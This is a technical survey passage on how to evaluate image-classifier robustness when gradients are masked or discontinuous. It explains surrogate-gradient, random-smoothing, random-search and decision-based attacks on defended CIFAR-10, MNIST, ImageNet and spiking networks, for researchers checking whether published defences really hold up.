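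To measure the effect on images, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the two terms have slopes of opposite sign and split them into two groups by which term's slope is larger in size. They add up the size of the combined gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. For example, if the wrong-logit term has a slope of 5 and the other term −2 at one pixel, and the slopes are 1 and −7 at another, the totals are 3 and 6 and the ratio is 2. A high ratio is a sign that the measured robustness may be wrong, but it doesn't predict by how much.

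A more direct test is to attack each term of the loss separately. On four defended CIFAR-10 networks, PGD did better when it maximised only the wrong logit than when it maximised the whole loss, even though a single term contains less information and should make a weaker attack. For one of these networks, Ma and colleagues plotted the margin loss along the direction that lowers the true logit. The loss was flat in that direction and rose sharply in the opposite one, so the attack had to make the model more confident in the right answer before it could make the model misclassify the image.

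Their margin decomposition attack spends the first part of each run on one term of the margin loss, alternating between the two terms from one restart to the next, then switches to the full loss. Of 17 defences based on adversarial training, six had robust accuracy more than two percentage points lower under this attack than under the best single attack tried before. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, which trains a model towards less than full confidence, as a major cause of the imbalance. The usual checks for obfuscated gradients do not detect this imbalance, so the separate-term test is worth running even on a model with no visible steps.

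### Repairing the gradient of a step

If an operation has a zero or undefined derivative, no choice of loss or step size will help, and the evaluator has to supply a surrogate gradient. The simplest case is a model that rounds each pixel to one bit at a threshold of 0.5. Write q for the rounding and f for the rest of the model. The straight-through estimator treats q as if it had returned its input unchanged, with a derivative of 1. Athalye and colleagues use it in attacks on defences that clean up an image before classification:

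1. Round the current image x to get b = q(x).
2. Run f on b, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to b.
3. Use that gradient as if it were the gradient at x, and take an ordinary PGD step from x.
4. Round the new image, classify it, and stop if the label is wrong.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.2 with a positive gradient, and the attack has a budget of 0.4 and a step size of 0.1. The pixel moves to 0.3, 0.4 and then 0.5. After the first two steps, it still rounds to 0 and the loss has not changed. After the third, it rounds to 1. An attack that stopped when the loss stalled would have missed this change. With a budget of 0.2, the pixel could not reach 0.5, so the robustness would be real.

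Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) extends the idea to operations that don't roughly preserve their input:

1. Find a smooth function s whose output is close to that of the faulty operation.
2. Run the model forwards with the original operation.
3. On the way back, use the derivative of s in its place.
4. Take the attack step and test the result on the original model.

The attack should normally use the replacement s only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using s on the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective on one defence and useless on another. They also warn that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

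For one-bit rounding, a natural s is a sigmoid curve, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 around 0.5. A constant k sets how steep it is. The resulting derivatives are:

| Pixel value | True derivative | Straight-through | Sigmoid, k = 10 | Sigmoid, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.066 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.000015 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | Undefined | 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

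For an ℓ∞ attack on a model that rounds only its input, the choice among these stand-ins makes no difference, because each multiplies a pixel's gradient by a positive number and so leaves its sign unchanged. The choice matters for an ℓ2 attack, because the sigmoid gives more weight to pixels that are close to flipping. If the rounding happens deeper in the network, the choice matters for every norm, because each pixel's gradient is then a sum over many rounded values and the stand-in determines their weights.

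Athalye and colleagues broke thermometer encoding, among other defences, with BPDA. With ten levels, its thresholds are 0.1 apart. A budget of 8/255 lets a pixel at 0.66 move between 0.63 and 0.69, which crosses no threshold, so its encoding cannot change. But the permitted range is 0.063 wide, so about six in ten pixel values can flip a bit. Replacing each threshold with a smooth ramp gives the attack a direction to push those pixels.

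BPDA can also help with operations whose derivative is correct but useless. In the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the threshold filters are off for black pixels, so they pass back a derivative of zero. An evaluator can treat the filters as always on during the backward pass. In the earlier example, where the loss rises by 5 per unit of filter output, a pixel at 0.29 would then receive a derivative of 6.7 instead of 0.

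Defences that use randomness need a further repair. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws:

1. Draw several random settings of the defence.
2. Compute the gradient at the same image under each of them.
3. Average the gradients and take one attack step.
4. Judge the final image on fresh draws.

The method works only if the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, which fails for functions with jumps. Suppose a model adds uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to a pixel before rounding it to one bit. A pixel at 0.45 then becomes 1 in a quarter of draws, and the average output rises with a slope of 5 as the pixel goes from 0.4 to 0.6. But the derivative is zero in almost every draw, so the average of the derivatives is zero too. An attack on such a model needs to use BPDA within each draw and average across draws.

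Noise can also supply the missing derivative. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) obtains a surrogate gradient by shifting a neuron's input up and down by a random amount and measuring the change in the neuron's output. The change is non-zero only if the two shifted inputs lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Its average over many random amounts is a smooth bump centred on the threshold.

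### Spiking networks

Spiking networks have steps by design. Each neuron accumulates input as its membrane potential until it fires, and the potential resets after each spike. Training already requires a surrogate gradient, but a surrogate that is good enough for training can be poor for attacking, so an attacker who reuses it may wrongly assume that the problem is solved.

Xu and colleagues attacked the same networks with seven surrogates, changing the derivative but not the forward pass. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that Auto-PGD made the networks misclassify, using ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.031.

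| Network | Weakest surrogate | Strongest surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 94.6% |
| HIRE (adversarial training for spiking networks), CIFAR-100 | 26.2% | 95.9% |
| Adversarial training with generated images, CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 56.0% |
| TIC (training that controls when information arrives), CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 100% |

Tested only with the weakest surrogate, HIRE would look like a strong defence. No surrogate was best throughout, so an evaluator has to try several. One built from exponential pieces was among the two weakest on the undefended VGG-16 but the strongest on an ImageNet network, where attacks using it succeeded on 81.2% of images at a budget of 0.0062, compared with 43.8% for a rectangular one. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) also found that attackers who vary the surrogate's shape beat those who keep the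 one used in training, and it tests its networks against an ensemble of surrogates.

More recent work adjusts the surrogate during the attack. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, start from a trade-off. A sharp surrogate resembles the true step but is almost zero for neurons far from their threshold. A flat one reaches every neuron but distorts the gradient. They measure the loss of gradient at a distance d from the threshold as the share of the surrogate's area that lies within d. For a surrogate based on the arctangent, with sharpness a, that share is

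G(d) = (2/π) · arctan(π·a·d/2).

G climbs quickly at first and then levels off, so its average over many distances is never more than its value at the average distance. To keep the average below a chosen limit, it is therefore enough to set the sharpness from the average distance. A limit of 0.87 gives a sharpness of about 3.1 divided by that distance. A neuron that stays 0.5 from its threshold on average gets a sharpness of 6, and one that stays 0.05 away gets 61. The attack works as follows:

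1. Run the network on the current image and record how far each neuron is from its threshold at each moment.
2. Update a running average of that distance for each neuron.
3. Set each neuron's sharpness from its average, and lower it slightly if the distance has varied a lot.
4. Compute the gradient with these surrogates and take an attack step.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues combine this with a new version of PGD that uses momentum, adapts the step size for each pixel and caps every move. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, attacks broke 75.1% of images with the training surrogate, 84.0% with the best fixed arctangent surrogate and 88.4% with the adaptive one. About two-thirds of the gain came from choosing a better fixed surrogate, which any evaluator can do. The effect was larger on a network of parallel spiking neurons, a newer type without a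 reset, where the share of images that survived fell from 21.4% with the training surrogate to 1.4%.

These attacks need many steps. With the adaptive surrogate, the success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps. Short tests can rank attacks in the wrong order. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a gradient based on average firing rates beats the training surrogate. In 100-step tests with Auto-PGD, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that it did worse, with a success rate of 63.9% against 75.4% for the training surrogate. They suggest that the earlier comparisons favored attacks that make fast early progress, because they used only 10 steps.

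The adaptive attack's published success rates also underestimate how often an attack can succeed. When the network encoded its input as random spikes, an older attack that combines firing rates and timing did slightly better, at 63.6% against 62.8%, even though both averaged over random draws. The supplement to the 2026 conference version shows that a larger correction for varying distances would have raised the 88.4% success rate to 89.3%.

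Some defences change the distance between a neuron's membrane potential and its firing threshold, which surrogate gradients depend on. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a training penalty that pushes membrane potentials away from the threshold. They argue that this makes the gradients sparse and so limits the strongest possible attack. This should bring some real benefit, because a neuron far from its threshold needs a larger change to flip. But their bound uses the size of the gradient, which in a spiking network is the surrogate's gradient. The penalty would shrink the gradient from a fixed, narrow surrogate even if the network became no harder to fool. An attack that widens the surrogate as the distances grow can separate any real gain in robustness from this effect. The method also makes neurons fire at random, so the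 attack has to average over draws too.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) reports that some spiking networks are robust without any defence. Their best undefended network kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 22.7% for a network trained for robustness. Luu and Luu attribute this to sparse gradients and looked at gradient norms to rule out masking. But their PGD attack took only seven steps with one surrogate, which is too weak a test to support a claim of natural robustness. Xu and colleagues made an undefended network of the same family, SEW-ResNet18, misclassify 92.3% of the images it had classified correctly. In Luu and Luu's test of a SEW-ResNet18, the figure was about 53%. The two networks differ in training and in how they encode images, so the results don't strictly contradict each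 other.

### Quantised and semi-discrete networks

Quantised networks store numbers in a few bits to save memory and energy. Rounding the values that pass between layers creates steps in the loss, but rounding only the weights does not, because the weights stay fixed during an attack and the loss remains continuous in the pixels. At 8 bits the steps are so small that the straight-through estimator is usually a close approximation. At one bit, every layer has the same problem as the binarised image, and the errors from the substitute gradients accumulate across layers during the backward pass.

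Software often provides no gradients for the integer arithmetic of a deployed quantised model. The evaluator can instead attack a floating-point copy that rounds in the same places, but then has to check every adversarial example on the deployed model. An example that barely crosses the copy's decision boundary may not cross the deployed model's. Saving an image as an 8-bit file adds another rounding step, which erases any change smaller than half of 1/255.

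A semi-discrete network has a discrete step partway through an otherwise smooth computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Kai Wang, 2026) describes one that classifies each image twice. An ordinary classifier first assigns a label to every image in a batch. The model then averages the features of the images that share a label, mixes these averages with stored ones from the training data, and gives each image the label of the nearest mixture. If a small change alters a first-stage label, the averages jump. Each image's final label also depends on the other images in the batch, so an evaluator should keep the batch fixed when comparing attacks.

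BPDA provides a gradient for the hard choice, but it doesn't remove the jump. The gradient at one step is computed from averages that may no longer exist at the next. Kai Wang therefore also attacks two smoother models and tests the resulting images on the real one. The first is the ordinary classifier alone, and the second replaces the hard labels with probabilities in both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues had found that smoothing the forward pass weakened their attacks, so neither a hard nor a smooth forward pass is always better, and an evaluator should try both. The protocol also includes Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient.

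This testing showed that an early version of the defence, which used only the batch averages, owed its apparent robustness entirely to masking, and examples computed on the ordinary classifier transferred to it. The final version improved the robust accuracy of existing models by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points, for instance from 74.1% to 76.4% on CIFAR-10. To save computation, the tests on the CIFAR datasets used a quarter of the test images, and the attacks took 40 steps instead of the usual 100. On 2,500 images, a gain of 0.4 points is ten images. Using the shorter attacks on the original models too does not make the comparison fair, because an attack on a model with jumps may need more steps than one on a smooth model. The larger gains are more credible, though a longer attack could still reduce them.

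### Where a repaired gradient still misleads

A surrogate gradient describes the effect of a small change near the current point, but a step affects the loss only when a change is large enough to cross it. Suppose two one-bit pixels, a and b (0 for black, 1 for white), affect the loss by −a − b + 4ab. When both are black, the straight-through gradient is −1 for each, so the attack keeps them black. Turning only one white does lower the loss by 1, but turning both white raises it by 2. The surrogate gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing each pixel alone but not the effect of changing both. A random start that turns one of them white would fix this, because the gradient for the other pixel then becomes 3.

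Under ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, the attack may also fail even when its steps point in the right direction. If the repaired derivatives are similar across the background, an ℓ2 step spreads the change over so many pixels that none crosses its threshold. One remedy is to change only the few pixels with the largest repaired derivatives at each step, and to try several values for the number of pixels changed.

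To test whether a surrogate is useful, the evaluator can move each of the 10 or 20 pixels the surrogate ranks highest across its threshold and record the original model's loss. Repeating this with randomly chosen pixels gives a baseline. If the surrogate's choices raise the loss no more than random ones do, its gradient contains little usable information, and more attack steps or restarts are unlikely to help.

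## Choosing and running gradient-free attacks

Gradient-free attacks work from the model's outputs, so they can run even when the derivative is zero or undefined. But many of them estimate a slope by querying the model at points close to the current image. If the loss is flat across those points, the estimate is also zero.

### A step in one dimension

Take a single black pixel with value x, which the attacker may set anywhere from 0 to 1. The loss L is 0 for values up to 0.3 and 1 beyond, and the model misclassifies the image whenever the loss is 1. The derivative at x = 0 is zero. A finite difference replaces it with a measured slope,

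(L(x + h) − L(x)) / h,

where h is the width. With a width of 0.01, both losses are 0 and so is the slope. With a width of 0.4, the slope is 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the attack brightens the pixel.

A search that starts on the misclassified side doesn't need the slope of the loss. Suppose the attacker begins at x = 1 and keeps halving the interval between a misclassified point and a correctly classified one. The model is wrong at 0.5, right at 0.25, wrong at 0.375, wrong at 0.3125 and right at 0.281. After these five queries, the attacker knows that the step lies between 0.281 and 0.3125.

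The narrow difference and the halving search both use no gradients, but only the halving search finds the adversarial example. A gradient-free attack must also make at least one query that lands beyond the step. For example, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports that, with an ℓ2 budget of 2, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 16.7% accuracy under the paper's attack and between 80% and 96% under three other score-based attacks. One of those three, SignHunter, changes every pixel by the same amount, which is 0.07 for this budget, so a black pixel can never reach 0.3.

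### Estimating a slope from scores

The simplest score-based method estimates the gradient by finite differences, one pixel at a time, and passes the estimate to an ordinary gradient-based attack. Each attack iteration on an MNIST image needs 785 queries, one for the image itself and one for each pixel. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image with three colour channels needs 150,529. Schott and colleagues used this method on all their MNIST models and repeated every attack with several finite-difference widths, which is sensible when the distance to a step in the loss is unknown.

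Two cheaper methods shift all pixels at once in a random direction. Natural evolution strategies (NES) draws each pixel's shift from a normal distribution. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, turned it into an attack. With n random directions u₁ to uₙ and a width σ, the estimate is

ĝ = 1/(2nσ) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

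This is an estimate of the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of L(x + σu) over all random directions u. To see why, write z for x + σu and p for the density of the noise. The smoothed loss is then

L_σ(x) = ∫ L(z) · p(z − x) dz.

Only p depends on x, so differentiating with respect to x leaves L as it is. For normal noise, the derivative of p(z − x) is p(z − x) · (z − x)/σ². Putting σu back in place of z − x gives

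gradient of L_σ(x) = average of L(x + σu) · u / σ.

Replacing u with −u leaves the average unchanged, and combining the two versions gives the formula for ĝ. The derivation never differentiates L, so it holds for a loss with jumps.

In the one-pixel example, smoothing turns the step into a gradual S-shaped rise. The table shows the slope of that rise at x = 0 and how often a random shift moves the pixel past 0.3.

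| Width σ | Slope of the smoothed loss at 0 | Draws that cross the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | None in practice |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2 in 5 |

The slope is greatest when σ equals the distance to the step. With a much smaller σ, the formula is still correct on average, but detecting the slope would take impractically many queries.

Averaging exact gradients over the same noise, as EOT does, fails at such a step. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) uses the same step function to show that averaged gradients are biased at a jump. The estimate from function values is unbiased but has higher variance. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) still describes this as the basic trade-off between the two estimators.

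Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) moves every pixel up or down by exactly δ, with random signs:

1. Draw n lists v of random signs, one sign per pixel.
2. For each list, query the model at x + δv and x − δv.
3. Multiply the difference in loss by v, divide by 2δ, and average over the n lists.
4. Take a step along the average, project back into the budget, and repeat.

For each pixel, SPSA's estimate averages to a finite difference across a gap of 2δ, taken while every other pixel moves randomly up or down by δ. Unlike NES, SPSA therefore gets no contribution from a threshold more than δ away from the pixel's value, however many random sign vectors it draws.

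The attack budget limits which finite-difference widths are worth trying. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, no pixel can change by more than 0.031, so steps in the loss further away don't matter and wider differences are wasted. An ℓ2 budget of 2 lets a single MNIST pixel go from black to white, so widths up to 1 are relevant. But NES and SPSA shift all pixels together. A width of 0.3 on 784 pixels is a change of ℓ2 length 8.4, over four times the budget, so the estimated slope comes from images the attacker isn't allowed to use. Measuring differences one pixel at a time avoids this. On images as small as MNIST, this is the better choice for ℓ1 and ℓ2, although it misses pairs of pixels that raise the loss only when changed together.

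### What SPSA revealed about published defences

Uesato and colleagues brought SPSA into robustness evaluation to attack defences whose gradients were missing or useless. They used a width of 0.01, a batch of 8,192 and at most 100 steps, so an image on which the attack fails takes more than 800,000 queries.

Two defences lost nearly all their robustness to SPSA. The first compressed each image as a JPEG file, which involves rounding, before classifying it. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, its accuracy was 15% against examples computed on the undefended network and 0% against SPSA. The second, PixelDefend, moves each image towards one that is more likely under a model of natural pictures. SPSA reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%. The 10% figure comes from only 100 images because each query to PixelDefend takes a lot of computation, but it is close to the 9% that Athalye and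 colleagues reached by repairing the gradient. The paper's other broken defences fell to gradient-based attacks on the complete model, so those results are not evidence that SPSA works.

A width of 0.01 was enough for JPEG compression, probably because its rounding steps are small and close together. But with a threshold filter at 0.3, a black pixel would need a width thirty times larger.

Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA on a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, where they did not expect masking. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar pattern for a stronger network, with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. This agreement is good evidence against fine ripples in the loss, which would mislead PGD but largely cancel out over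 SPSA's width of 0.01, and weaker evidence against a step in the loss beyond that width.

An attack's strength depends heavily on the number of queries and very little on whether it uses SPSA or NES. The next table, with results from the same paper, gives the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet network under attack. Its accuracy was 75% before the attacks, each of which ran for up to 300 steps. ZOO is an earlier attack that estimates slopes one pixel value at a time.

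| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

An evaluator who stopped at 256 estimates per step would have credited a completely undefended model with about 30% robust accuracy.

### Random search

Square Attack estimates no slope. It proposes a large change to part of the image and keeps it if the loss improves. The version for ℓ∞ works as follows:

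1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and shift all its pixels to +ε or −ε from their original values, with one random sign per colour.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if the true label's score falls relative to the highest other score, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model makes a mistake or the queries run out.

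On an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3 over 10,000 queries. Squares work well against convolutional networks, whose filters cover small square patches. On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions.

In the ℓ2 version, all pixels share one budget. The attack picks two windows, restores one to the original pixels, and uses the freed budget for a high-contrast pattern in the other. Over many rounds, the change can become concentrated in a few places. If the whole ℓ2 budget of 2 were spread evenly over one 3-by-3 square, each pixel there would change by 0.67, far past a threshold at 0.3. Because its proposals always use almost the full budget and can concentrate it this way, the attack crosses steps that finite differences miss.

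The attack is weaker where the loss is exactly flat. It keeps a change only if the loss strictly improves, so moves that leave the loss unchanged do not accumulate, and a single proposal has to cross the step. In practice, a slight slope often remains, as with the small filters in the MNIST network. The paper's convergence proof does not apply here, because it assumes a smooth loss and covers only a variant of the attack.

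Random search can also replace many PGD restarts. Logit squeezing is a defence that penalises large logits during training. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an MNIST network trained this way had 70.6% accuracy with one starting point and 5.0% with 10,000. A single run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced its accuracy to 2.6%.

### Starting from a misclassified image

Decision-based attacks start beyond the step, from an image the model already misclassifies, and move back towards the original image. They search for the smallest change that still causes a mistake, so the evaluator counts the images for which that change is within the perturbation budget.

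Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified input and moves toward the original in random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. It adjusts the step size during the run. Each query yields one bit of information, which is whether the label is still wrong.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put those rejections to use. HopSkipJump, which first appeared under the name Boundary Attack++, goes through these stages:

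1. Blend the original image with random noise until the model misclassifies it.
2. Halve the distance to the original repeatedly, as in the one-pixel example, until the image lies just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.
3. Try many small random shifts u. Score each +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is right, subtract the average score, and average score times u. The result points away from the boundary, into the misclassified region.
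4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and return to stage 2.

Stage 3 applies the same smoothing argument to a label instead of a loss. The label jumps at the boundary by definition, so a jump in the loss there does no harm. The first round uses 100 shifts and round t uses 100√t, so 25,000 queries are enough for about 50 rounds.

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on undefended networks. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance of the adversarial examples, so lower is better for the attacker.

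| Dataset and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump is far faster in every case, but on MNIST its lead has nearly disappeared by 20,000 queries. An evaluator who owns the model and can query it freely can run both attacks with little effort.

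Steps in the loss can still hinder both attacks after the start. At an ℓ2 distance of 2 from an MNIST image, the random shifts in stage 3 have a length of 2/784, or 0.0026. They can show which of the brightened pixels matter near the boundary, but they are too small to lift a dark pixel over a filter's threshold. The pixels that the starting noise happened to brighten therefore limit what the attack can find. Several runs from different starting images are a better use of queries than one very long run.

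The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced, minimises the number of changed pixels:

1. Set random pixels to black or white (salt-and-pepper noise) until the model misclassifies the image.
2. Go through the changed pixels and reset each one to its original value if the image stays misclassified.
3. Repeat the pass until no pixel can be reset.

Each pass takes one query per changed pixel, at most 784 on MNIST. Every step moves a pixel fully to its noise value or fully back, so it can cross a threshold at any distance. The attack can also find groups of pixels that work only in combination, because it begins with many pixels changed and resets the unnecessary ones. It stops when resetting any one of the remaining pixels would make the attack fail, even if replacing three of them with two others would still work. Starting from a different noise pattern may leave fewer pixels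 changed.

### Following the boundary with gradients

On a model with threshold filters, an attack that begins on the far side of the step can use the model's own derivatives instead of spending thousands of queries to estimate them. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, built such a hybrid of the Boundary Attack and gradient-based attacks:

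1. Start from the closest available image that the model assigns to another class.
2. Halve the distance to the original up to ten times to find the decision boundary.
3. Compute the gradient of the difference between the true label's score and the rival's. It is perpendicular to the boundary.
4. Find the step that brings the image closest to the original while staying on the boundary, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, and moving no further than a set radius.
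5. Repeat from the new image.

The fourth stage is a small optimisation problem, which Brendel and colleagues solved separately for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Only the radius needs tuning.

On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the hybrid attack had a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard gradient-based method that starts near the original. On the same group's CIFAR-10 network, where PGD's gradients are informative, the hybrid left 57.0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and PGD left 57.1%. One would expect a large gain on the first network and a negligible gain on the second if the benefit comes mostly from starting beyond a step.

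The hybrid attack needs a usable gradient at the boundary, so on a model that binarises its input, the evaluator has to add a surrogate gradient or use a purely decision-based attack.

Another white-box method uses the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. The set of active ReLUs divides the space of images into regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the pixels. Finding the nearest misclassified point inside one region is therefore a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. Solving it for every region would give the true smallest perturbation, but there are far too many regions, so Croce and Hein (2018) sampled them at random in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, extended the method from about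 10,000 neurons to more than 2.5 million. Their version draws random points near the best adversarial example so far, solves the problem in each point's region, moves to any closer adversarial example it finds, and stops after 400 or 500 regions.

The attack is gradient-free only in that it takes no steps along the gradient. It needs all the weights, and the coefficients of the linear function it computes in each region are the gradient. Its advantage is that there is no step size to choose. A threshold filter is just a border between two regions, and because the search stays near points that already fool the model, it works on the side where the filter is on. Croce and colleagues found that PGD and two other established attacks overestimated ℓ2 robustness, sometimes by a large margin, on networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and on networks with provable guarantees.

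### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack needs almost no queries to the target. Schott and colleagues computed perturbations on a substitute network with several gradient-based methods, then scaled each perturbation up or down to find the smallest version that fooled the target. Scaling matters for models with steps because a perturbation that fails at one size may cross a threshold when enlarged.

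A suitable substitute model for a transfer attack is hard to find. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out that two networks of the same design can differ greatly inside if they are trained from different starting weights. They estimate that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks cannot refute a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50%. The exception is when the substitute is nearly identical to the target but smoother, such as the same network with its rounding step removed.

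### A network with jumps in every layer

The k-winners-take-all defence relies on true discontinuities, and its designers tested it mainly with gradients. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced the ReLUs in standard networks with an activation that keeps a layer's k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If a layer produces 3.00, 2.99 and 1.00 and k is 1, the next layer receives 3.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change in the image raises the second output to 3.01, the next layer receives 0, 3.01 and 0, and later layers amplify the jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that in wide layers even very small input changes alter which outputs are kept. They argued that no smooth approximation of the activation could work, because its errors would build up from layer to layer.

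Xiao and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 networks kept a tenth of each layer's outputs. Under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, these networks had 13.1% accuracy without adversarial training and 50.7% with it, compared with 0% and 43.6% for ordinary ReLU networks. The only black-box tests were transfer attacks, under which the two networks had 62.6% and 73.4% accuracy, respectively. Xiao and colleagues concluded that gradient-based attacks were the stronger threat and that their defence had improved worst-case robustness.

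Tramèr and colleagues argued that gradient-based attacks are not always stronger than black-box ones. For example, rounding an undefended network's outputs very finely makes all its gradients zero, but an attack using finite differences would still break it. They also plotted the score margin of a k-winners-take-all network along a random direction and found short plateaus separated by jumps, all within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient at any point therefore describes only the current plateau. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, it seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

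The final attack averaged over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps, with noise as large as the perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 0.16% with it.

| CIFAR-10 network with k-winners-take-all | Claimed accuracy | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.7% (Tramèr and colleagues quote 50.0%) | 0.16% |

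The activation had therefore cancelled the benefit of adversarial training, presumably because the attack used during training could not find the adversarial examples either.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed estimating the slope from scores, but the formula they give averages the network's own gradients. Their attack therefore uses smoothing but is not gradient-free, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that they did not test an attacker who only queries the network. Averaged gradients miss the contribution of the jumps themselves, as the one-pixel example shows. They probably sufficed here because the gradient on each plateau is not zero, so the average over thousands of plateaus still shows the general trend. On a network that binarises its input, the same average would be zero. An evaluator who meets an unfamiliar discontinuity should try averaging gradients and, separately, averaging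 score differences, with noise about as large as the budget.

### High dimension, randomness and query limits

A gradient estimate from a fixed number of random directions gets less accurate as images get larger. For a loss with a constant slope, an estimate from n random directions in d dimensions has a cosine of about √(n/(n + d)) with the true gradient, where 1 means perfect alignment. With 100 directions, this is 0.34 on MNIST, 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, 8,192 directions give only 0.23. An attack can still succeed with such poor estimates on an undefended model, where almost any movement towards the boundary is enough, but a robust model leaves much less room for error.

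Most current black-box attacks fail against adversarially trained ImageNet models. This is poor evidence that the models are robust, because the attacks would also fail if adversarial examples existed but were hard to find in 150,528 dimensions. An evaluator can check an attack's strength by running it with the same settings on a comparable model already known to be vulnerable.

According to Carlini and colleagues, randomised models were the most common kind of model on which gradient-free attacks failed. Their scores are noisy, and a finite difference magnifies the noise by dividing it by a small number. If each score varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, a two-sided difference with δ = 0.01 has an error of about 3.5, which can easily exceed the slope. With δ = 0.1, the error is 0.35. Averaging 100 repeats cuts it by another factor of ten but takes a hundred times as many queries. Random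 search keeps changes that looked good by luck, and a halving search continues in the wrong half after one wrong answer. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with random outputs.

Randomness can also make an attack look more successful than it is. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified even unchanged test images 5% to 10% of the time. A few thousand random trials per image brought its MNIST accuracy below 50%, mostly because the model was bound to make a mistake in that many tries. At an error rate of 5% per query, querying a model 100 times with the same unchanged image would produce at least one error 99.4% of the time. An attack on a randomised model should count as successful only if the model also misclassifies the image in most of a fresh set of queries.

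Published query counts mostly show how expensive an attack would be for a real attacker. For targeted attacks on an undefended ImageNet network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries when they could read the scores. With only the top label, they needed 2.7 million. Their label-only attack adds random noise to many copies of the image and uses the share that receive the target label as a substitute score. One commercial service at the time charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries, so a million would have cost $2,400 or more.

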